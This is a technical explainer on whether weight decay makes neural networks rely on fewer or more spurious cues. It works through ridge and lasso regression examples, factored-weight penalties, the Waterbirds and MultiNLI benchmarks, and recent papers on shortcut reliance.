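# Does weight decay push neural networks toward fewer and more spurious cues?

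## What weight decay does and what a spurious cue is

Weight decay is a standard part of training neural networks. A network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. With weight decay, each step also shrinks every weight by a small fraction. The technique dates from the 1980s, and its traditional purpose was to prevent overfitting, which is when a network fits accidents in the training examples that do not recur in new data. Published recipes for large models still include weight decay, though researchers now explain its benefits differently. It is much less settled whether weight decay also changes which parts of the input a network's output depends on.

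Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019) built a training set for classifying bird photographs as waterbirds or landbirds. In it, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A network could score 95% on those photographs from the background alone, but it would then misclassify every waterbird in front of land, such as a gull in a bamboo forest.

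The suspicion that weight decay makes that failure more likely contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that a network under stronger decay depends on fewer cues, where a cue is any feature of the input on which the output depends. The second is that the remaining cues are more often spurious, like the background. A network might drop the background and keep the bird, which would make the first claim true and the second false. Or it might keep both cues but depend less on the bird and more on the background.

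Suppose two cues predict the label equally well in training, but one needs smaller weights to do it. Pressure toward small weights favors that cue, whether or not it will still predict the label in next year's photographs. Weight decay would therefore push networks toward spurious cues if it really works as a pressure toward small weights and if the cue that needs smaller weights is usually the spurious one.

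### The update rules

Two procedures go by the name of weight decay. The older reading treats it as an L2 penalty: add λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength. (Derivations usually put a factor of one half in front, which tidies the gradient.) Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves the weights w against the gradient of the loss ∇L(w) on a small batch of examples, with a step size η called the learning rate. With the penalty, the step becomes

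w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

On the right-hand side, each weight shrinks by the fraction ηλ and then takes its ordinary gradient step. For plain SGD, penalizing large weights is therefore the same as shrinking all weights at each step.

Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD, breaks this equality. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed a variant, AdamW, that keeps the shrinkage out of the division:

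w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m/(√v + ε)

Here m and v are running averages of the loss gradient and of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, put the contrast in its simplest form. Write C for the divisor that belongs to each weight, and leave out the averaging of gradients:

Adam with an L2 penalty: w ← w − ηλw/C − η∇L(w)/C

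AdamW: w ← w − ηλw − η∇L(w)/C

With the L2 penalty, the divisor applies to the shrinkage as well, so a weight whose gradients typically have size 0.1 shrinks a hundred times more slowly than one whose gradients have size 0.001. AdamW shrinks both at the same rate, using what is called decoupled weight decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes in its derivation that momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one, breaks the exact equality between the two forms even for SGD.

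The difference between an L2 penalty and decoupled decay matters for any argument that assumes the penalty is lowest for the solution with the smallest weights. That assumption is true of an L2 penalty, but Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay when the optimizer rescales weights unequally. If AdamW's divisors stayed fixed, it would amount to a penalty on the sum of C·w², with a larger C for weights with large gradients. In practice the divisors change at every step, so no fixed penalty describes AdamW, and a theorem about L2 penalties is at best a guide to what it does.

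### Strengths in current use

Values of λ mean little without the learning rate η. Loshchilov and Hutter originally wrote the shrinkage factor as 1 − λ, but the usual form now multiplies λ by η, as in the equations above and in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026).

The default weight decay for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, is 0.0001. Recent self-supervised image models, which learn from unlabeled pictures, use much larger values. *Growing to See* (2026) uses 0.05 for a masked autoencoder, and *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) either holds the value at 0.04 or raises it from 0.04 to 0.4. The image runs in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) start at 0.04 and reach 0.1 after ten passes through the data.

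Language-model pretraining has settled on a weight decay near 0.1. Apte lists that value for three large open models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the recipe in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) applies it under both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices. The models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which run from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, use 0.06 to 0.10. Their developers chose λ through 1/(ηλT), where T is the number of training steps. This quantity is the time over which decay discounts old weight values, as a fraction of the run. For the largest model, each step shrinks a weight by about 0.001%. Ignoring gradient updates, 450,000 steps at a steady learning rate would leave about 1% of a weight's starting value. Convention may explain the 0.1 as much as tuning does, since a value of 0.6 gave one model with a billion parameters its lowest validation loss in *Weight Decay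 Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026).

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, often uses no weight decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets it to zero for supervised fine-tuning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) sets it to zero for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists 0.0 and 0.1 for its two supervised fine-tuning runs, and *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) uses 0.1 throughout. Even 0.1 has little effect in that last paper's DPO runs, where the learning rates are at most 0.0000005, so ten thousand steps of decay would shrink a weight by about 0.05% at most.

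### Decay also changes how training proceeds

A network may switch cues when an experimenter raises λ even if the new cue does not need smaller weights, because λ also changes the course of training.

The clearest demonstration comes from networks with batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and variance. Halving all the weights that feed such a layer leaves its output unchanged, so shrinking the weights does not by itself change what the network computes. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with SGD, weight decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer ResNet from 73.6% to 77.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They attribute the gain to decay's effect on the effective learning rate. Only the direction of the weights matters in these layers, and a step of a given size turns small weights further than large ones. The effective rate is therefore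 roughly the learning rate η divided by the squared norm (overall size) of the weights. Without decay, the weights grew and the effective rate fell tenfold in the first 50 passes through the data, while with decay it stayed roughly steady between the scheduled cuts in η.

They then tested the explanation by a transplant. They trained a network without decay and, after each pass through the data, rescaled each normalized layer to the norm it had in the run with decay. The rescaling could not change the network's predictions, only the effect of later steps. It removed almost the entire gap in accuracy, and adding decay to the final layer alone closed the rest. (The other two mechanisms in the paper's title concern K-FAC, an optimizer that uses curvature information.)

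D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, extended the argument beyond normalized layers. They trained image classifiers with the same λ at different learning rates, then dropped every run to the same low rate. The runs finished with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, so final weight size could not explain the difference. They propose gradient noise as the explanation. The usual classification loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Weight decay prevents that growth and keeps the loss above zero, so the random error in each batch's gradient never disappears. They conjecture that this lasting noise acts as a second, hidden penalty on how sharply the outputs respond to changes in the weights. In their sweeps, the best test errors lay along a curve where the product of η and λ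 was constant.

Language models, by contrast, see most of their data once, and D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and test loss even without decay, so there was little overfitting to prevent. Decay still lowered the final training loss of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They reproduced the decayed run's whole loss curve without decay by using a learning-rate schedule that matched its effective rate. This worked only in full numerical precision. In the 16-bit format that most large runs use, training without decay diverged.

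They conclude in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften "never" to "seldom" in their closing section. "Seldom" fits the evidence better, because the language models were small and the experiments measured loss and test error, not which cues the networks used. Weight decay also still pulls weights toward zero. Apte works through a loss with a single weight, curvature a, and a minimum at c. Gradient descent with constant decay of strength λ settles at ac/(a + λ), short of the minimum. The weight loses a larger share of its value when a is small, which is one reason to take the "fewer cues" claim seriously.

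When Sagawa and colleagues raised λ on their bird photographs from 0.0001 to 1.0, they also cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001, the highest rate at which training stayed stable. Any change of cue between the two runs could therefore come from either setting. A cleaner design would match the effective learning rate, as Zhang and colleagues did, or try several learning rates at each λ.

### Core features, spurious features and how to measure them

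A core feature determines the label both in training and after deployment. In the bird task, the core features are the bird's body and plumage. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but not after the data change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a spurious correlation as any correlation, however strong, between the target and a feature outside the set relevant to the intended task. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the intended task. If the task were to name the habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the shortcut.

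The same survey distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some correlations exist in the world; for example, waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. A correlation that exists in the world holds most of the time, so a network can depend on it heavily and lose little average accuracy.

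Reliance is how much the output depends on a feature. Encoding is whether a simple classifier can pick the feature out of the hidden layers, the stages between input and output. A network may encode the shape of the beak but barely use it. "Fewer cues" could therefore mean that decay erases features from the hidden layers, or only that the final layer stops using them, which is much easier to repair.

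The most common measure of reliance on a spurious cue is worst-group accuracy. The experimenter splits the test examples into groups by label and spurious attribute, computes the accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. Under ordinary training on the average loss (empirical risk minimization, or ERM), Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy measures reliance on the cue only indirectly, because other problems can lower it too. That classifier had fitted every training photograph, including the rare gulls on land, so it may have failed partly because it memorized the exceptions instead of learning a general rule. A network that is worse at everything will also score lower.

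A more direct test changes only the shortcut. One version reverses it by putting every waterbird on land, and accuracy far below chance then means that the background affects the network's predictions more than the bird does. Another version replaces the background with a blank or neutral one, and the drop in accuracy estimates how much the network relied on the original background. Some of that drop may occur only because blank backgrounds are unfamiliar to the network.

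To test whether the hidden layers encode the core feature, which neither earlier test shows, researchers use last-layer retraining, or DFR. They freeze the hidden layers and refit only the final layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. If worst-group accuracy recovers, the hidden layers had encoded the core feature, but the old final layer had underused it. If accuracy stays low, the core feature is either missing or too entangled with other features for a single layer to extract.

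### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence on weight decay and shortcuts comes from three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues prepared, each with labels for one known shortcut.

| Benchmark | Label to predict | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
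| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed sentences with a negation word |

To make Waterbirds, the bird task, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, which let them choose how strongly bird type correlates with background. Their test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the groups that are rare in training have enough test examples for a stable score.

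CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" to write contradictions, so those four words became the shortcut. In both datasets the correlation was already in the data, and researchers can't make more examples of the rare groups by pasting images together, as they can with the birds. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues instead reshuffled the data and set aside half of it for validation and testing.

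## How a penalty divides weight between two cues in linear regression

Linear regression with a squared loss and an L2 penalty has an exact solution for every penalty strength λ. We can therefore compute the penalty's effect on each cue without the learning-rate effects that complicate experiments on deep networks.

Suppose the label equals a core feature x, which has mean zero and variance 1. A spurious feature y has mean zero, standard deviation (or scale) s, and correlation ρ = 0.9 with x. In the bird task, x would be a single number summarizing the bird, and y would be one summarizing the background. The model predicts w_x·x + w_y·y, and training minimizes the average squared error plus λ(w_x² + w_y²). Assume unlimited training data, so there is no sampling error.

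The solution is the standard formula for ridge regression, the statistician's name for linear regression with an L2 penalty. In the notation of *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025), with λ for the penalty, it is

w = (C + λI)⁻¹R

Here C is the covariance matrix of the features, I is the identity matrix, and R lists each feature's covariance with the label.

### Two cues of equal scale

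With s = 1, the formula gives

w_x = (1 + λ − ρ²)/D and w_y = λρ/D, where D = (1 + λ)² − ρ²

The table's last two columns show the average squared error while the 0.9 correlation holds and after it disappears. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1 in both.

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share of total weight | Error, correlation intact | Error, correlation gone |
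|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 24% | 0.015 | 0.126 |
| 0.436 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 39% | 0.066 | 0.348 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 43% | 0.154 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 47% | 0.720 | 0.843 |

Without a penalty, the spurious feature gets no weight, because x already predicts the label perfectly. Any positive λ gives it some. Its weight peaks at λ = √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.436 here, and then falls. But its share of the total weight keeps rising toward ρ/(1 + ρ), or 47%, as λ grows, because the core weight shrinks faster.

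Dividing weight between two cues lowers the penalty because the penalty squares each weight. A single weight of 1 adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, while two weights of 0.5 add only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. When the cues are nearly interchangeable, splitting the weight between them reduces accuracy very little and lowers the penalty by up to half.

We can also write the unpenalized weights (1, 0) as the sum of two parts, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first part responds to what x and y have in common, and the second to the difference between them. Because x and y usually move together, the common direction has a variance of 1 + ρ = 1.9, and the difference has a variance of only 1 − ρ = 0.1. An L2 penalty multiplies each part by variance / (variance + λ). At λ = 0.1, the common part keeps 95% of its size and the difference keeps 50%, so the parts become (0.475, 0.475) and (0.25, −0.25). They add up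 to (0.725, 0.225), as in the table. Without the penalty, the spurious weight was zero because the second entries of the two parts canceled. The penalty shrinks those entries by different amounts, so they no longer cancel.

So the first claim, that a penalty leaves fewer cues, is false for an L2 penalty in this example, where the model goes from one cue to two. L2 penalties don't remove cues in other linear regressions either. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review of methods for choosing variables, notes that ridge coefficients approach zero as the penalty grows but do not settle there, so no variable ever leaves the model. It also says that the penalty affects strongly correlated variables most, and its illustration includes a pair with a correlation of 0.90.

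At very large λ, the formula reduces to w ≈ R/λ, and the correlations between features drop out. Each weight then depends only on that feature's covariance with the label, which is 1 for x and 0.9 for y, so it no longer matters that y is redundant once x is known.

The second claim, that the remaining cues are more often spurious, has more support here. When the scales are equal, the core weight always stays larger than the spurious one, but the model relies relatively more on the spurious feature as λ increases. Much of the damage would not show up in ordinary test error. At λ = 0.1, the model explains 98.5% of the variance in the label while the correlation holds, but its error rises more than eightfold when the correlation disappears. About 60% of the error after the correlation disappears comes from the shrunken core weight and 40% from the weight on y.

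### When one cue varies more than the other

If the spurious feature varies three times as much (s = 3) and the correlation stays at 0.9, the two weights at λ = 1 are almost identical, 0.213 for x and 0.212 for y. But y has about three times as much influence, because a change of one standard deviation in y moves the output by 0.64, compared with 0.21 for x. These products of weight and scale are called contributions below. The model's error is 0.12 while the correlation holds and 1.03 once it is gone, slightly worse than always predicting zero.

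A larger feature needs a smaller weight to make the same contribution, so the penalty on a given contribution from y is λ/s² instead of λ. At s = 3, that is a ninth of the penalty on the core feature. With this scale and a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the spurious contribution exceeds the core one once λ is above about 0.24. At the same correlation, any scale above 1/√ρ, or about 1.05, lets the spurious contribution exceed the core one at some λ.

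The penalty can also favor the core feature. If the spurious feature varies only a third as much as the core feature, it contributes 0.05 at λ = 1, while the core feature contributes 0.48. An L2 penalty therefore shifts reliance toward whichever correlated feature varies more, whether it is spurious or core. Whether the spurious feature is usually the one that varies more depends on the data.

In some real cases it is not, and a penalty helps in those cases. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied linear probes, which are regressions that predict some quantity from a network's internal activations. A probe can predict well from directions that the network does not use. To test for this, they changed the activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the network's output changed accordingly.

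One of their probes predicted people's birth years from 4,096 activations in the language model Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the probe's direction did not help change the model's answer. The error after the intervention was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. An L2 penalty of λ = 10,000 reduced the error to 7.1. A method that searches directly for the direction with the right effect reached 6.4.

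Emneby and colleagues explain this with the same formula. Along each independent direction of the activations, the weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance plus λ/n, where n is the number of examples. When λ = 0, even a tiny accidental covariance produces a huge weight in a direction that hardly varies, because the divisor is close to zero. A positive λ keeps the divisor at λ/n or above. In this case, the directions they call spurious were the ones that hardly varied. The figure of 7.1 is a best case because they picked the λ with the lowest intervention error. Stronger penalties made the probes worse again.

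Ridge regression gives different answers when the features change units, so the usual convention is to standardize them first (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). This still leaves a choice of how to scale them. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows that for features that are either present or absent, the penalized weight depends on how often the feature is present. The negation words in MultiNLI are such a feature. A word found in half of all sentences has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one found in 1% of sentences has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this effect for an L2 penalty but makes the estimates noisier.

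That remedy is hard to apply to an image classifier because its inputs are pixels, with no separate "bird" and "background" columns to rescale before training. The photographs and the hidden layers determine the relative scale of the two cues.

### An L1 penalty can drop the core feature

Unlike an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty does not favor splitting weight between two cues, because two weights of 0.5 give the same penalty as one weight of 1. This matters for neural networks because depth can make weight decay act more like an L1 penalty than an L2 penalty.

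An L1 penalty adds μ(|w_x| + |w_y|) to half the average squared error, where μ is the strength of the penalty. When the two cues have equal scales, the solution is w_x = 1 − μ and w_y = 0 for every μ below 1. Shrinking the core weight leaves a remainder of μx, whose covariance with y is 0.9μ. The penalty keeps a weight at zero unless its feature's covariance with the remainder exceeds μ, so w_y stays at zero.

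At s = 3 that covariance is 2.7μ, so y enters the model under any positive penalty. The weights are then w_x = 1 − 3.68μ and w_y = 0.99μ until μ reaches about 0.27, where the core weight becomes zero. From there until μ reaches 2.7, where the spurious weight also becomes zero, the model uses only the spurious feature, which fits both parts of the suspicion. Just above μ = 0.27, the model's error is 0.20 while the correlation holds and 1.66 after it disappears. Below 0.27, though, even the L1-penalized model uses two cues, while the unpenalized model uses one.

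Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved the general rule for when lasso, or L1-penalized regression, selects the right features. The rule depends on the sum of the coefficients in an ordinary regression that predicts the irrelevant feature from the relevant ones, with the sign flipped for any relevant feature that has a negative effect on the label. If the sum's absolute value is below 1, an L1 penalty of suitable strength selects exactly the relevant features, given enough data. If it is above 1, no penalty strength or amount of data makes the selection reliable. In the two-cue example the sum is ρs, which is 0.9 at equal scales and 2.7 at s = 3.

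Equal scales do not always protect the core features. Suppose the label is the sum of two unrelated core features, and a spurious feature of the same scale has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The two correlations add up to 1.2, so the rule fails. One weight on the spurious feature can partly replace two weights on core features, which lowers the penalty.

### Noisy labels and limited data

So far the penalty has not helped, because the unpenalized model was already perfect. With noisy labels and a limited training set, a penalty often lowers the ordinary test error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) derives how the same penalty affects spurious reliance.

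In their model, each input has a core part x and a spurious part y, each made of d numbers. The label is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus noise, and y predicts the label only because it is correlated with x. To measure spurious reliance, they replace the core part of an example, say a boat on blue water, with that of an unrelated example, such as a truck. Their measure, 𝒞, is the covariance, over many such swaps, between the model's output on the altered input and the original label. The new core part carries no information about the original label, so any covariance must come from the spurious part, which here is the water.

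In the two-cue example, 𝒞 is w_y·ρ·s. At equal scales it is 0.20 at λ = 0.1, 0.28 at λ = 0.436 and 0.25 at λ = 1. The final drop occurs because a strong penalty shrinks the whole output, and 𝒞 shrinks with it. Dividing this covariance by the standard deviation of the output gives a correlation, which rises from 0.27 to 0.48 to 0.54 over the same values of λ. A low 𝒞 under a heavy penalty therefore does not show that the model has gone back to relying on the core feature.

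Bombari and Mondelli first prove that at λ = 0, with enough examples for a unique solution, the expected value of 𝒞 is zero. Ordinary regression returns the true weights plus an error that depends only on the label noise. The true weights on the spurious part are zero, and the noise is as likely to push their estimates up as down. A single training run can still produce some reliance on the spurious part by chance, but this becomes small when there are many inputs and far more examples than inputs.

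For λ above zero, their first theorem gives a formula for 𝒞 that is accurate when d and the number of examples n are both large. It is the same formula as with unlimited data, except that a larger number τ replaces λ. When there are more examples than inputs, τ is at most λ/(1 − 2d/n). With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the penalty acts as if it were up to 1.67 times its nominal strength.

They also derive upper limits on 𝒞 that agree with the arithmetic above. One limit rises with the variance of the spurious part along the direction in which it varies most, and falls as more of y becomes unpredictable from x. They interpret large variance along one direction as a form of simplicity. In a plain blue background, for example, all the pixels change together, so most of the variance lies along a few directions.

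Practitioners usually choose the λ with the lowest error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Bombari and Mondelli's main result is a proof that, under certain conditions, this λ lies in a range where 𝒞 is positive and still rising. Within that range, raising λ from zero at first both improves the test score and increases spurious reliance, because a blue background helps to identify boats as long as most boats have one.

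The conditions are strict. The data must be Gaussian, and the core features must be uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. The ratio of inputs to examples must stay below a limit, which is lower when labels are noisier or when core and spurious features are strongly correlated. If the inputs were many copies of the two-cue pair at equal scale, with a noise variance of 0.25, the limit would require about 1,050 examples per input. A color version of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has about 30.

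The conclusion can still hold when the condition fails. The paper's simulations used 800 inputs and either 1,000 or 2,000 examples, too few to meet the proof's condition at any correlation. The pattern still appeared, with test error still falling around λ = 0.1 while 𝒞 was rising.

The result also gives the direction of the effect but not its size. With more data, the noise in the estimated weights falls, the best λ moves toward zero, and 𝒞 at that λ falls. A ridge regression tuned on plentiful data may therefore have very little added spurious reliance.

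### Checks on images, and a penalty nobody added

Bombari and Mondelli repeated the linear regression on Color-MNIST, using only the digits zero and one. About 93% of the zeros were blue and 93% of the ones were red, so color was a shortcut. Reliance on color was near zero at small λ, rose until λ reached about 10, and then fell as the outputs shrank. In the Gaussian simulations, the peak came at a λ of about 1. Strengthening the correlation between color and digit increased reliance on color at every λ.

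In their linear check on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they held λ at 1 and tested the role of simplicity instead. They kept 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks, treated the central 22-by-22 square as the core feature and the rest as background, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the background. 𝒞 fell as the noise broke up the background's dominant directions, which the theory predicts for a less simple feature.

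They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 300 units on both datasets. At high λ it behaved like the linear model, with 𝒞 falling toward zero. At λ near zero, spurious reliance remained substantial, whereas linear regression had shown none. In a further test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the shortcut was an added visual effect with a correlation of 0.95, 𝒞 rose only mildly with λ before falling. The networks were therefore already using the shortcut without a penalty, which left less room for a penalty to increase their reliance on it.

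Bombari and Mondelli explain this through over-parameterization, which means having many more weights than training examples. Their test case is a random features model, a network whose first layer stays fixed at random values and whose final layer alone learns. They prove that when such a model is wide enough, its predictions match those of a linear regression with the effective penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n)·(μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p)

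Here p is the width of the model, μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function (the function each hidden unit applies to its input), and μ̃² measures the nonlinear remainder. The first term does not contain λ, so the model acts like a penalized regression even with no weight decay. This effect is stronger when there are many inputs per example or the activation is strongly nonlinear.

In their simulation with 400 numbers in each part and 2,000 examples, tanh, a common activation function, gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 at λ = 0, and 𝒞 was clearly positive. A nearly linear activation gave about 0.005, and 𝒞 was close to zero. With those penalties, the two-cue example at equal scale gives spurious weights of 0.15 and 0.02.

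Linear regression without a penalty ignores the shortcut, but this result does not carry over to wide random features models. Switching off weight decay does not stop them from relying on the shortcut, because λ is only one of two terms. The theorem does not cover networks that train all their layers, which might behave differently.

### Can an L2 penalty be trusted to shrink a shortcut?

In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their first proposition is that an L2 penalty never makes the absolute value of a shortcut's coefficient larger than it would be without the penalty. They add that this is not guaranteed for an L1 penalty.

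Their setting differs a little from the one above in that an expert has marked some core features as known causes of the label. The penalty applies only to the remaining core features, which they call unknown concepts, and to the shortcuts, since nobody can tell the two apart in advance.

But the two-cue example appears to be a counterexample. Suppose x is an unmarked core feature, y is the shortcut, and a third, marked feature is unrelated to both, so including it doesn't affect the result. The shortcut's coefficient rises from 0 without a penalty to 0.225 at λ = 0.1.

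The error seems to be in the last step of the proof. Hong and colleagues correctly show that an L2 penalty shrinks each coefficient separately after the coefficients are rotated into new directions. They then treat each rotated coefficient as if it belonged to one original feature. In the two-cue example, the rotated coefficients are the common part and the difference. Both shrink, but the shortcut's coefficient is the common part minus the difference, and it grows from 0 to 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225. The argument establishes only that the combined size of all the penalized coefficients cannot increase, which is a weaker result.

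Their point about L1 holds, but their example is imprecise. They take a core feature and a shortcut that are identical, and argue that the L1 penalty must put all the weight on one of them. But splitting that weight into two positive weights has the same L1 penalty as putting it all on one. The s = 3 case above shows the point more clearly, because the L1 penalty there replaces the core feature entirely.

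A second proposition asks when a penalty removes a shortcut completely, for a shortcut S that is an exact combination of a marked core feature and an unmarked one: S = δ_c·C + δ_u·U. Let the label be β_c·C + β_u·U. If the L2 penalty covers all three weights, as it does in their proof, their algebra gives the shortcut a weight of

(β_cδ_c + β_uδ_u)/(1 + δ_c² + δ_u²)

When C and U are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the numerator is the covariance between the shortcut and the label. The penalty therefore removes the shortcut only if the shortcut does not predict the label. Exempting the marked feature from the penalty changes the shortcut's weight to β_uδ_u/(1 + δ_u²), which is zero when the shortcut overlaps only with marked features.

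Hong and colleagues' experiments on artificial data fit this second formula well. The label was 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, with the two C features marked and the two U features unmarked. When the shortcut was a mixture of C₁ and C₂ alone, every penalty they tried worked. When the shortcut was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, the L2 penalty divided the weight between the shortcut and the unmarked features, and the L1 penalty put all of it on the shortcut. L1 penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, and after standardization a weight of about 2.3 on the shortcut replaces weights of 1 and 2 on U₁ and U₂, which sum to 3. Hong and colleagues report that both penalties increased the model's dependence on the shortcut in this case, which contradicts their first proposition for L2.

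They also varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unmarked core feature, and measured squared error on test data in which the shortcut was random. Training error was essentially zero throughout.

| Correlation in training | Test error, no penalty | Test error, L1 | Test error, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.0001 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
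| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 |

The L2 penalty helped when the shortcut was nearly unrelated to the unmarked feature, but at a correlation of 0.41 it made the test error six times as large as with no penalty. The L1 penalty did no harm until the last row, where its error jumped. This resembles the two-cue example, where the L1 solution takes a different form once ρs passes 1.

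The unpenalized column is an unreliable baseline, however. A linear model can have zero training error and a large test error here only if the shortcut was almost an exact combination of the other inputs. Many sets of weights then fit equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights. An L2 penalty can therefore do worse than one particular unpenalized run, which refutes any guarantee that the penalty helps but does not establish its typical effect.

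When Hong and colleagues replaced the linear model with a small neural network and penalized its first layer, the penalties failed even in the easy case, where the shortcut overlapped only with marked features. They also fitted linear models to features extracted from standard datasets. On a version of MNIST in which color predicted the label perfectly in training but the relationship was reversed in testing, raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) On MultiNLI, strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the negation shortcut but also made the predictions worse.

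The MNIST gain is the best result for penalties in this group of studies, but it depended on exempting the marked features from the L1 and L2 penalties. Those features came from a second model, which Hong and colleagues had trained on images with random colors. Standard weight decay shrinks the weights on both core features and shortcuts.

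## Whether weight decay leaves fewer features in deep networks

In the linear regressions above, an L2 penalty divided weight among correlated cues, and only an L1 penalty removed any. This result doesn't necessarily carry over to weight decay in deep networks, even though weight decay matches an L2 penalty under plain SGD. A deep network multiplies its weights together from layer to layer, and an L2 penalty on two factors is not equivalent to an L2 penalty on their product.

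### How multiplying weights changes the penalty

Suppose a weight w is the product of two trainable numbers, a and b, and the L2 penalty applies to a and b separately. Many pairs give the same w. For w = 0.25, the pair (1, 0.25) has a penalty (a² + b²)/2 of 0.53, while the pair (0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 0.25. In general,

(a² + b²)/2 = |ab| + (|a| − |b|)²/2

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when a and b have the same size, so the smallest possible penalty for a given w is |w|. Balancing the two factors lowers the penalty without changing the output, so a network that minimizes loss plus penalty will balance them. The penalty then becomes an L1 penalty on w, which can hold a weight at exactly zero.

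Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, extend this to D factors, where the penalty on their product w becomes proportional to |w| raised to the power 2/D. They prove that the factored and unfactored problems have the same local and global minima. They use this result to make networks sparse, splitting every weight into factors and multiplying them back together after training. However, training does not always find the sparse minima. With four factors per weight, a small image network became 99.4% sparse at a high learning rate, but at a low one it generalized equally well without becoming sparse.

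If each cue in the two-cue example gets its own pair of factors, the earlier L1 results apply. When the spurious feature has three times the core feature's scale, any penalty strength between about 0.27 and 2.7 leaves only the spurious cue, so weight decay in a deep network can lead to fewer and more spurious cues, as suspected.

Adding factors makes the penalty remove cues more strongly, but it also weakens the penalty's bias toward the spurious cue. To predict the label on its own, the spurious feature needs a weight of 0.3, and the core feature needs a weight of 1. With two factors, the spurious feature's penalty is 30% of the core feature's. With four factors it is 55%, and with ten it is 79%. As the number of factors D grows, the penalty approaches a plain count of the cues in use, which ignores feature scale. A plain count would favor the core feature, because each feature counts as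 one cue and only the core feature predicts the label exactly.

### What happens when cues share hidden units

In an ordinary fully connected layer, every hidden unit receives every input, so cues do not have separate chains of factors. In a two-layer linear network with inputs x and y and a single output, one hidden unit can carry both cues, and the smallest penalty for the overall weights w_x and w_y is √(w_x² + w_y²). Two overall weights of 0.5 then have a penalty of 0.71, compared with 1 when the cues have separate factors, so sharing brings back the incentive to split weight between cues.

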